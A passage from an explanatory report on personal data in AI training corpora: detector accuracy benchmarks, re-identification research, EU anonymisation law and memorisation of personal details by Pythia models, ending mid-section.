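Hong and colleagues warn that many of these hits are false. Presidio mistook random strings of digits or letters for identity and account numbers. They therefore used Presidio and keyword searches only to choose which samples to inspect, and counted a sample only after a person had checked it.

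The checks found credit cards with names and security codes, US driving licences and social security numbers, passports from several countries, and birth certificates. The team did not estimate how many such documents the full dataset contains. It traced one social security number, in a military document, to a social media account in the same person's name. The copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

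The audit also found named people alongside the kind of sensitive fact in Marta's post. Their sexual orientation appeared in 22 samples, their religion in 42 and their race or ethnicity in 81. Several of these samples came from news articles, and the people named in them may well have agreed to the disclosure.

The team searched for résumés by keyword and found 3,770 samples, and 3,634 of the images could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. The team then searched for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and graduation year. This left 168 résumés. Most gave contact details, and some listed a disability, a criminal record, or the birth dates of the person's children.

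Since the sample is a thousandth of the dataset, 168 résumés suggest about 168,000 in the whole. The 95% confidence interval runs from 136,000 to 200,000, and its lower end is the headline figure of "at least 136,000". A count of 168 in a random sample has a standard error of about its square root, 13. The interval extends roughly two and a half standard errors each way because the team widened it to allow for making several estimates at once. It accounts only for sampling error, not for résumés that the keywords missed or those of people without a public profile, so the true number is probably higher.

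To test the blurring, the team ran Amazon's commercial face detector, Rekognition, on 100,000 random samples. It found a face in 1,445 samples where SCRFD had found none. The team sorted these by hand into 854 real human faces, 357 drawings and 234 mistakes. Scaled to the full dataset, the 854 real faces imply 109 million images with faces but no blurring, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. This is also a minimum, since it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and images in which SCRFD found only some of the faces.

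SCRFD found a face in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, so it missed every face in only about 3% or 4% of the images with faces. Scaled up to the full dataset, that small miss rate gives the hundred million. Most of the missed faces are under 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a child.

Text corpora drop images, so they mostly exclude the faces and photographed passports. The counts don't apply to text corpora either. Presidio flagged an email address in one caption in 800, whereas C4 has at least one address per 48 documents, probably because captions are short and web pages often end with contact details.

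The source, Common Crawl, and Presidio's weakness on strings of digits do carry over to text. Résumés also exist as ordinary web pages, and a filter like Dolma's would mask the email address and phone number on one but leave the name, the employers and the children's birth dates. The audit's method of running a second detector on a random sample and having people check where the two detectors disagree would also work on text. However, the audit's text searches were mainly in English, and hand-checking limited it to millions of samples out of billions.

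### How accurate text detectors are

Benchmarks measure misses directly, because every personal detail in their text is labeled. Most use invented people, since publishing real people's details would expose them. They often report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 records from a larger set that a language model wrote in 25 languages, containing 51 types of personal detail. Presidio scored an F1 of 0.195, a multilingual GLiNER model 0.320 and OpenAI's Privacy Filter 0.512. The general-purpose models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, scored 0.597 and 0.636.

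The gap is wider for the most sensitive details, such as health, religion, sexual orientation, crime and dates of birth. Presidio found 7% of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio mostly has no label for such facts, so its low score reflects limited coverage more than mistakes. Vats and colleagues caution that generated text may state a religion or an illness more plainly than real people do. Still, the language models could at least look for Marta's diagnosis, which every filter in the previous section left in place.

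In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the model of that name on 32 datasets. On most of the privacy datasets, it found 70% to 85% of the personal details, but only 31% to 54% of the items it flagged were correct. It did best on email addresses, with an average F1 of 0.78, and phone numbers, with 0.76. The average was 0.40 for people's names, the type for which developers most need a trained model.

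These scores somewhat understate how well the detectors mask text, because Uppala counted a hit as correct only if it began and ended at exactly the right character. If a detector flags "Dr Lee" where the answer key has "Lee", that counts as one miss and one false hit, although masking it would still hide the name. Vats and colleagues scored the same model both ways, and its F1 was 0.171 with exact boundaries and 0.512 when any overlap counted.

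Benchmark labels also differ on what counts as personal. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) test a small detector they built at Cisco on two public benchmarks that they relabelled with a language model. One of these, AI4Privacy, contains the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" and labels the code as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. For five types of number, 59% to 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels.

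The scores depended heavily on which labels were used. On social security numbers, the Cisco detector's recall was 92% under the new labels and 24% under the old ones, for the same output. The new labels are also disputable, since two language models asked to judge a sample of the disagreements between the two sets agreed with the new labels only about 70% of the time. A developer can therefore learn very little from a recall figure without knowing the labelling rules, but can compare detectors scored against the same labels.

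Hsu and Berlin also set every detector to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of detail, which is closer to how a filter would run on ordinary text. At that setting, all four detectors found at least 98% of AI4Privacy's email addresses under the new labels. They found 81% to 95% of the phone numbers, and the Privacy Filter did best.

Real documents are harder to redact. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested redaction on US police reports they obtained through public records requests. Under their strict measure, a single missed detail fails the whole report. Presidio left at least one name in 71.3% of cases, the Privacy Filter in 66.6%, and GABRIEL, which they ran with GPT-5.4, in 22.8%.

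The team's own tool, which uses GPT-4.1 to redact reports for California prosecutors, left a name, a mention of race or a description of skin colour in 3.3% of narratives. Fixing errors found during testing had cut its failure rate by nearly 80%, so its lead partly reflects tuning for this task.

A detector can have such high failure rates even if it catches most names. If a report mentions people 20 times and the detector has a 98% chance of catching each mention, independently of the others, its chance of catching all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About one such report in three would still contain a name. Forum threads in which people keep greeting one another by name have the same problem.

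| Test | Measure | Presidio | OpenAI Privacy Filter | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records in 25 languages (Vats and colleagues) | F1, any overlap | 0.195 | 0.512 | 0.636 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Same records, sensitive details only | Recall | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.77 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Synthetic medical questions (Uppala) | F1, exact match | 0.273 | 0.464 | 0.702 (GPT-4o) |
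| AI4Privacy (Uppala) | F1, exact match | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.543 (GPT-4o) |
| Police reports (Walia and colleagues) | Cases with a missed name | 71.3% | 66.6% | 22.8% (GPT-5.4) |

Presidio comes last in every row, but makers of open corpora use it and simpler patterns because these tools cost much less to run.

### Languages, names and usernames

Average scores conceal how much the misses vary by language. Uppala ran the Privacy Filter on a test of people's names in 12 languages. Its F1 was 0.40 in English, 0.20 in Spanish and 0.05 in Italian. In Ukrainian and Farsi it was 0.03 and 0.04, so the filter found almost nothing. The English score is low partly because the text is encyclopedic and OpenAI trained the model to leave public people's names in place, but that cannot explain the gap between English and Ukrainian. Uppala also checked whether the model was splitting words in some scripts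 into too many pieces, but this did not fit the pattern. The most likely remaining cause is that the training data covered some languages much better than others.

Even detecting numbers depends on language, because the words around a number show what it is. Among card, tax and social security numbers that both sets of labels agreed on, Hsu and Berlin's detector found at least 97% in each of six European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and in Telugu. NVIDIA's GLiNER model found 41% in Hindi. Some of its misses were numbers it had flagged as the wrong type, such as a Hindi speaker's tax number labelled as a bank code. This is a failure for a company that blocks messages by type, but it hardly matters for a training corpus, since the filter would mask the number anyway.

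Combining detection methods finds more personal data but still misses much of it. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) reports a recall of 60.5% across 13 locales for its hybrid system, compared with 43.7% for language models without special training and 36.2% for named-entity recognition.

Hand-labelling a few examples may help more. Uppala trained an older multilingual model on 100 labelled examples each in French, German and Spanish, and it beat the Privacy Filter in all three, with an F1 of 0.76 against 0.62 in French. The text was synthetic customer-support messages, so 100 examples per language may not be enough for the variety of the open web.

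Within one language, detectors do better on some people's names than on others. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) put thousands of names into 32 sentence templates from real customer-service chats, then ran Presidio and the commercial filters of Amazon and Google on the resulting sentences. They associated a name with a group if more than 75% of the people with that name reported belonging to the group.

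Among first names matched for frequency, Google's filter missed 51% of those associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people and 19% of those associated with white people. Amazon's missed 38% and 25%, respectively. Presidio missed 29% and 26%, which was not a significant difference. On a list of New York babies' names, however, Presidio missed 33% of names associated with Black families and 26% of those associated with white families.

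These are 2022 versions, and the companies may have improved them since. All three did much better on the full names of members of Congress, of which Presidio missed 8%. Web forums are closer to the harder case, because neighbours usually refer to each other by first name only, as with Marta and Jonas.

Newer language models still have trouble with rare names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium. One is Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that a model can take for Albania. They placed these names in two-sentence texts that would make sense whether the name referred to a person or a thing.

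Twelve language models found between 59% and 87% of these names, while all but one found at least 96% of the most popular American first names. GPT-5 found only 12% of the names that resembled minerals. Flair, a conventional NER model, found 83% overall, more than nine of the twelve language models did. A developer who can't afford a large model may therefore find nearly as many of these names with a conventional one.

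The texts are deliberately ambiguous, and human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a selection of these names as people, so the result is best read as a worst case. But a rare name narrows down who someone is far more than a common one does, so missing one is a greater privacy risk.

OpenAI's documentation for the Privacy Filter lists uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and references with many honorifics among the things the model may miss, which is consistent with the tests.

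Pham and colleagues also tested more than 4,000 Reddit usernames that look like ordinary hyphenated phrases, such as "day-of-the-dog". GPT-5 mini found 37% of them and two other models found about 20%. On the usernames of Reddit's most active accounts, the three found 87%, 82% and 62%. The underscore and digits in fellrunner_marta84 make it recognizable as a username, but if someone posts about an illness as "day-of-the-dog", that username is likely to stay in the corpus even if the developer pays for a language model to filter it.

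### What filters remove by mistake

Many of the strings that detectors flag as names are not private people's names. *SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) tests whether detectors can separate personal details from other names and contact details. It uses 8,688 generated medical and legal questions that contain both the writer's own details, which count as personal, and names and contact details unconnected with the writer, which do not.

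Presidio found about 80% of the writers' names, but its precision was 17% to 18%, so more than four in five of the names it flagged were wrong by this standard. Llama 3, a language model instructed to find only personal details, had a precision of 65% to 73% but found fewer of the names. A small model trained on the legal questions and tested on the medical ones, or the reverse, had a precision of 87% and found about 90%. A filter can evidently learn to distinguish personal details, at least within text that one pipeline generated.

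The standard itself is too narrow for privacy law. Jonas did not write Marta's post, so Savkin and colleagues would presumably have counted his name as a false positive. The GDPR still protects him, and it protects public figures too. Masking a politician's name is therefore a mistake if the developer wants to protect only private individuals, but not if the goal is to remove personal data.

A filter that masked every name would remove much public knowledge. Hong and colleagues found that about 113,000 of their 12.8 million samples mentioned someone from a list of about 48,000 living celebrities, mostly actors, athletes, musicians and politicians. Citations would lose the most, as they consist largely of names, dates and numbers. After full masking, a sentence crediting a discovery might read "PERSON and PERSON showed in DATE", and a model could not learn from it who discovered what.

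Masking every name that Presidio flagged in C4 would also have removed ordinary words. Nearly half of the hits were false, so about 690 million strings that are not names would have been replaced, or nearly two per page. Low precision on names would damage most pages, while low precision on passport numbers does almost no harm to a corpus.

The measured effects of filtering on trained models are small, but they come from milder filters than one that masks every name. Image models trained on blurred and unblurred versions of CommonPool performed similarly, although only 76% of SCRFD's face detections were correct in the CommonPool tests. Soldaini and colleagues' comparison altered too few pages to show whether filtering harms a model. Names probably matter more to a language model than faces do to an image model, since questions about history or literature are largely about named people. A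 convincing test would train two models on the same text, one with every name masked, and compare their factual knowledge as well as their fluency.

Filtering can also change which groups of people a corpus mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured this for seven filters that target offensive or low-quality text, not personal details. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive and linked the people named in them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and origin. They counted how many mentions each filter would remove.

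A widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For minorities and people from formerly colonised countries, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. The classifier Dolma uses for hateful text removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women, three times the rate for Western men. Occupation explains part of the gap between women and men. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering.

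Two classifiers that keep pages resembling Wikipedia or popular Reddit links are exceptions to this pattern. They removed far more text, and they cut mentions of men more than mentions of women. The second removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women.

Stranisci and Hardmeier did not test filters for personal details, which could have a different bias. Masking removes only a few words, so it should silence people less than deleting their sentences does. Dolma's rule of deleting any page with six or more detected personal details carries more risk. The rule is meant to catch leaked lists, but it would also delete an entire village noticeboard page on which six residents had each left a phone number.

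## Can people still be identified after their names are removed?

Filters leave most of a post in place, and a few ordinary facts together can fit only one person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft the board opened to public consultation in July, illustrate this with a street camera. Several people on the street wear black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog. Anyone watching can pick that person out without knowing their name.

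### Counting the people who fit

In 2002 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a measure of the risk of re-identification. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k rows. Suppose a hospital publishes its patients' diagnoses with three quasi-identifiers, birth year, sex and district, and k is 5. Anyone who looks up a neighbour in the table by those three details finds at least five matching rows, and has at most a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. To raise k, the hospital can publish decades of birth instead of years, or leave out unusual patients.

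For a forum post, it makes more sense to count residents than rows. Suppose the 900 people of Velm break down like this:

| What a reader knows | Residents who fit |
|---|---|
| Lives in Velm | 900 |
| Runs | 60 |
| Works in health care | 12 |
| Works in health care and runs | 3 |
| Is the midwife | 1 |

Masking Marta's first name, username and email address doesn't change the last row, because that count depends only on her job and her village.

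If a filter also masks the village name "Velm", it is harder for a stranger to identify the person. A country may have hundreds of villages of about 900 people, but far fewer have hills, their own midwife and a junior running group that meets on Tuesdays. The stranger may not need to work out the village from these details, since C4 and FineWeb store each page's web address next to its text.

k-anonymity suits text badly. A table has a fixed set of columns, so its publisher can decide which ones are quasi-identifiers, whereas in a post any remark can be one. The EDPB's examples include "the one with the northern accent". Even in a table, a high k hides only which row belongs to whom. If all five patients who match a neighbour's details have multiple sclerosis, the reader has learned the neighbour's diagnosis anyway.

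### Early demonstrations

Sweeney used US census data to show that the combination of postcode, birth date and sex was unique for 87% of the US population, a result cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). She also bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, and used it to find the state governor's records in hospital data released without names. Six voters shared his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three who lived in his postcode.

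In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each username with a number. New York Times reporters examined the searches listed under one number, which included landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and several people with the same surname. They traced them to a 62-year-old woman in the town, who confirmed that the searches were hers. The number gave her very little protection because it linked all her searches together, and hashed usernames have the same weakness.

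In 2006, Netflix published 100 million film ratings for a competition, with subscribers' names replaced by numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov calculated that knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates would be enough to single out 99% of subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong. They compared the data with about 50 public profiles on the film site IMDb and found two convincing matches.

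Sweeney and the Netflix researchers used structured data, and the reporters spent their time on one person. Forum posts are unstructured, and few reporters would spend a week identifying an ordinary poster. For years, this gave people who posted under a pseudonym some practical protection.

### What language models infer from posts

Language models can infer personal details from ordinary text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The team first spent about 112 hours reading the comments and noting what it could infer about each writer's age, sex, education, job, income, relationship, location and birthplace. It then compared the models' answers with the 1,066 of its own that it was fairly sure of.

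GPT-4, long since superseded, was the best of the nine models tested. It agreed with the researchers on 85.5% of the personal attributes, including 86% of locations, 78% of ages and 62.5% of incomes, though there were only 40 incomes to test. The researchers estimated that it worked about 240 times faster than the human readers, at a hundredth of the cost. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre.

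Staab and colleagues then masked the comments with a commercial Microsoft tool, which removed mentions of places, people, organisations, events, dates, ages and other numbers. This is much more than corpus filters usually remove, yet GPT-4 still correctly inferred about 55% of locations. The masking worked best on details that writers stated outright, where accuracy across all the attributes tested fell from 85% to 44%. On the details that human readers found hardest to work out, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, but that comparison appears to rest on just 13 answers, since the percentages fit 9 and 8 correct.

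The 86% is probably too high for ordinary web pages, because the team drew its comments from 381 subreddits where people tend to mention personal details. Nobody checked the answers with the people who wrote the comments, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers. The team also inferred only attributes and did not go on to identify anyone, which would take more information, since tens of thousands of 35-year-old men live in Melbourne.

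### From a profile to a person

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people from descriptions that left out their names. They used 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The team removed the links, names and usernames, kept details such as employers and interests, and gave the agent a description of each person. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25, and declined to answer in nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent correctly identified 25% to 52% of the people, and 72% to 90% of the answers it gave were right.

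People who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying to stay anonymous, and they probably write more freely about their work than people who are. A second test came closer to real anonymity. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had published interviews with 125 scientists after redacting parts of them. The team ran its agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed past research. The agent proposed 11 names, and the team judged nine of them to be right. Nobody could confirm those nine, and scientists are easy to identify because they publish the projects they talk about. Still, the agent apparently identified 7% of the 125 scientists, even though Anthropic had redacted the interviews for release.

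The agent's searches are hard to measure precisely, so the team also built tests with a fixed pool of candidates. For each person, the software either picked an account from the pool as theirs or made no guess. The table shows the share of people it matched correctly when 99% of its guesses were right, alongside the result for an updated version of the Netflix method.

| Test | Candidates in the pool | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix method |
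|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Same Reddit user, earlier and later comments | 10,000 | about 33% | about 0% |
| Same Reddit user in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

The last test gave the software only users' opinions about films, and its result depended heavily on how much a user had written. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. In the LinkedIn test, also at 90% precision, recall fell fairly slowly as the pool grew, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The team extrapolates to about 45% for a million candidates, but that is a guess well beyond its data.

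All these figures assume that everyone the software looks for is in the pool. Someone searching for a real person often can't know that, and the precision then depends on how often it is true:

```
precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)
```

Here π is the share of people who have an account in the pool. T is the share of those people whom the software matches to the right account, and M is the share it matches to the wrong one. F is the share of people without an account in the pool whom the software matches to one anyway. With T at 30%, M at 3% and F at 1%, precision is 91% if everyone has an account in the pool. If only one person in a hundred does, precision drops to 23%, because most of the matches are then for people who have no account there. Similarly, even a good detector of passport numbers mostly flags other things, because passport numbers are rare.

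Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one in 10,000 of the people their software searched for were in the pool, a cautious version would still find 9% of those who were, and 90% of its matches would be correct. That requires the software to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the people who aren't in the pool, but they measured this error rate on only 5,000 people. Even if the software made no mistakes on them, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,700, and then fewer than one match in fifty would be correct. The evidence is much better for pools that contain most of the people searched for.

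Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which the best models could often re-identify people in Wikipedia articles but struggled with anonymised court decisions. Identifying people in a corpus is also harder than in these test profiles, each of which combined one user's posts. In a corpus, a person's posts are on separate pages, and a filter that removes or renumbers usernames makes them harder to collect. Many single posts would not identify anyone, though Marta's does.

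### Where EU law draws the line

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose corpus qualified would be exempt from nearly all the requirements in the legal sections that follow. Pseudonymised data is normally still covered, because someone with additional information can connect it to a person.

Under the EDPB's draft, which updates a 2014 opinion by its predecessor, information is personal data if it relates to a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which does not require a name. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero.

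The board interprets "means" broadly, to include a web search or the help of a firm that someone could hire. Cost, time, available technology and any accessible extra information all count. Depending on who could get hold of the data, a developer may have to consider journalists, neighbours, rogue employees and criminals. The board warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try to identify people. A legal ban on re-identification can make an attempt unlikely, but a ban in a contract only supplements technical protection. A dataset licence that forbids users to identify people therefore doesn't make the dataset anonymous.

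The board also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people. They have already done so, with each attempt costing one to four dollars.

The draft sets three criteria for the technical assessment. The table gives the second as the law firm William Fry summarises it in *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*. The last column applies each criterion to Marta's post after a filter has masked every name, the village, the username and the email address.

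| Criterion | Data meets it if | Marta's masked post |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of details is unique to one person | Fails, since hers is probably the only post by a runner with multiple sclerosis who is the midwife in a village of 900 |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to one about the same person elsewhere | Fails, since a search for one of its sentences may find the original page |
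| No Inference | Nobody can draw a conclusion about one person that depends on this data and could affect them | Fails, since a reader who recognises her learns her diagnosis |

The third criterion would be impossible to meet if every conclusion counted, so the board suggests comparing two versions of the dataset, one with the person's records and one without them, to see whether the same conclusion follows from both. For example, a corpus with thousands of posts by midwives might show that midwives often work nights. A reader could apply that to Marta whether or not her own post was included, so it doesn't count against the corpus. Her diagnosis does count, because it follows only from the version that contains her post.

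Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, although the law firm Sidley notes in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the draft is less definite about this in some places than in others. If the data fails a criterion, the next step is to check whether that failure allows somebody to single a person out. Linking a record to another equally vague record may not allow this, but linking Marta's masked post to the original does, because the original page shows her first name, village and email address.

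### The same data in different hands

Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, intervened at Banco Popular Español in 2017 and then invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were due compensation. It sent some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte with random codes instead of names. Only the SRB could link the codes back to people, as datenschutz notizen explains in *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*.

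Some of the commenters complained that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found in their favour. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice then set aside the annulment.

Part of the judgment favours the commenters. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. It also held that the SRB's duty to name the recipients depended on whether the SRB itself could identify the commenters when it collected the comments, which it could. The reasoning about opinions would also cover most forum posts.

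The court also accepted that coded comments need not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify who wrote them. The EDPB describes two limits on this. A contractor that handles data on a company's behalf has to treat it as personal if the company could identify the people in it. And if a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data on to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data is personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the holder too.

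For most scraped text, a developer who trains on a corpus that someone else has filtered is not in Deloitte's position, because the missing information is public. Deloitte could not connect codes to names because only the SRB had the list, but anyone with a search engine can look for the original of a masked web page. If the page has since disappeared, Common Crawl's public archive may still have a copy.

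### The proposed Article 25a

EU lawmakers may write the court's approach into the GDPR. The European Commission had proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under its text, quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could.

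The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments sit, dropped that change from the negotiating position it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, it instead proposes a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data. Such data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in it. If that party passed the data to someone who can, the transfer would again count as processing personal data. Contractors would remain under the GDPR in every case, and the EDPB would have to explain what counts as adequate pseudonymisation and anonymisation in practice.

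The two texts differ most on sharing data. The Commission's version would let a corpus publisher ignore whether downloaders might be able to identify people in the data, while the Council's version, which is close to the court's judgment, would not. Neither version is law. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the three institutions must agree on a text.

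Article 25a would mainly help companies that buy data from a holder who keeps the key, such as a hospital or a bank. It would do little for scraped text, because the GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation requires the additional information needed to identify people to be kept separately and protected, and nobody can do that with public pages. Replacing usernames with numbers or hashes is a standard pseudonymisation technique, but if the original thread is still online, the result may not legally count as pseudonymised data.

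### Is a filtered corpus anonymous?

Under these rules, a web corpus that has been through today's filters is not anonymous. Many published corpora are easy to classify because their filters leave names in place, and the EDPB treats a dataset that contains people's names as a simple case that needs no further analysis. It is harder to judge a corpus whose developer has masked every name, place, username and contact detail.

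Such a corpus would still contain posts like Marta's. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If some records are personal and others aren't, the whole dataset falls under the GDPR unless its holder handles the two parts separately. A developer could separate out software manuals or tide tables and treat those as anonymous. For forums, blogs and news, someone would have to check billions of pages for identifying combinations of details that no filter has a label for.

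The developer's best reply is that nobody will search billions of pages for one midwife, especially if the corpus never leaves the company's servers. The draft gives this some support with the example of a research institute that keeps patient data under strong security. The institute concludes that it can disregard the patients' friends and relatives as people who might identify them, because they are very unlikely ever to receive the data. By the same logic, a company with a well-guarded corpus could disregard Marta's neighbours.

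A developer assessing whether people can be identified could not disregard its own staff, who have the corpus and a web browser. They can look up a sentence in seconds, which is hardly a disproportionate effort, and the European Data Protection Board tells controllers not to rely on a lack of interest in identifying a particular person. The case for anonymity is stronger if the original pages were never public or no longer exist in any archive, but that is true of very little of a web-scraped corpus. The case fails entirely if anyone can download the corpus, since that includes neighbours and journalists.

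The draft could change after the consultation, and a court might accept a lower standard for a well-guarded corpus than the EDPB does. Until then, a developer covered by the GDPR should treat filtered web text as personal data and have a legal basis for using it. The filtering also needs a legal basis, because masking people's details is a form of processing. The EDPB also tells controllers not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people in it can still be identified, so a developer who has masked the names in a corpus should say only that the names have been masked.

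## Does filtering stop a trained model from revealing people?

Even if a developer keeps a corpus on its own servers, millions of people may use a model trained on it. Filtering prevents the model from memorising the exact strings that were filtered out, but the model can still memorise whatever the filter missed and guess personal details that were never in its training text.

### Repeating, guessing and inventing

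Memorisation is a model's retention of training text that it can reproduce when prompted, and extraction is getting that text out. In a 2026 study, Subramani and colleagues gave a model the text that comes just before a personal detail in its training data and had it choose the most probable next token each time. They counted the detail as memorised only if the output contained it exactly. In Marta's case, the prompt would be her post up to "write to", and the model would have to continue with marta84@example.org.

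Anyone who already has the page doesn't need the model, so this test is better at measuring what the model has stored than the risk to people. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) mostly count extractable memorisation, where the prompt is unrelated to the detail the model outputs.

A model can also give a correct answer by guessing. If a prompt mentions Ana Ruiz of the firm Acme (both invented), a model can write ana.ruiz@acme.example without having seen the address, because many firms build addresses that way. Models also make up addresses. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists, so the study counts only addresses that appear in the training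 data.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model learned a phone number from its training data or made it up. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono…* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Spanish man who gets calls from customers of clinics and online pharmacies because Gemini and ChatGPT gave out his number. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, one researcher thinks the number once appeared on business pages and ended up in the training data. Another thinks the models made it up, since they don't generate digits evenly and may keep producing the same combinations. Google also suggested that the number was invented, and an ordinary web search for it found nothing. If it was invented, filtering the training data could not have prevented the calls.

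A Gizmodo reporter asked ChatGPT for their own phone number and got one they had given up a few years earlier. ChatGPT is unlikely to have made it up. The number may have come from training data, but a chatbot with web search can also find a number on an old page, and filtering the training corpus doesn't prevent that.

### The Pythia study

Subramani and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the Pile. They checked by hand 1,750 hits from the detectors they had compared for their Pile counts and confirmed 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. For each one, they prompted six models with up to 80 tokens of the preceding text.

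The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details word for word. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

| Parameters | Email addresses (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 142) | All (of 483) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| 410 million | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 1.4 billion | 35 | 15 | 3 | 53 |
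| 2.8 billion | 42 | 18 | 2 | 62 |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 18 | 6 | 66 |

Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Phone numbers showed no clear trend, but there were probably too few hits to detect one. Models also reproduced area codes about five times as often as full phone numbers, and an area code can reveal where someone lives.

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, by Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), summarises earlier work which found that the share of text a model memorises rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the model's size or of the number of copies of a passage. The evidence on longer training is more mixed. Subramani and colleagues list it as a factor, but in their own test the average similarity between the output and the real detail stayed about level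 from step 70,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Borkar and colleagues cite several studies in which models memorised more as training went on, and they found that models also forget details and later reproduce them.

The study tested only models trained on unfiltered text, so it doesn't measure how much filtering helps. Subramani and colleagues left out OLMo, the Allen Institute's earlier family of open models, partly because its training corpus, Dolma, had already been filtered for personal details. Still, a model can't memorise a string that isn't in its training data, so there is a strong case for running at least a pattern filter.

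The Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, and the largest Pythia model reproduced a fifth of those in the sample. If that rate held for the whole corpus, the model could reproduce about 2.5 million. A filter with 98% recall would leave about 250,000 addresses in the text, of which the model might reproduce 50,000. These estimates are rough, and the true figures could be quite different, because the sample deliberately covered five kinds of source and many addresses occur more than once.

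### Is it memory or a good guess?

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), argues that tests like this one overstate memorisation, because the prompt often gives the answer away. They measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt:

```
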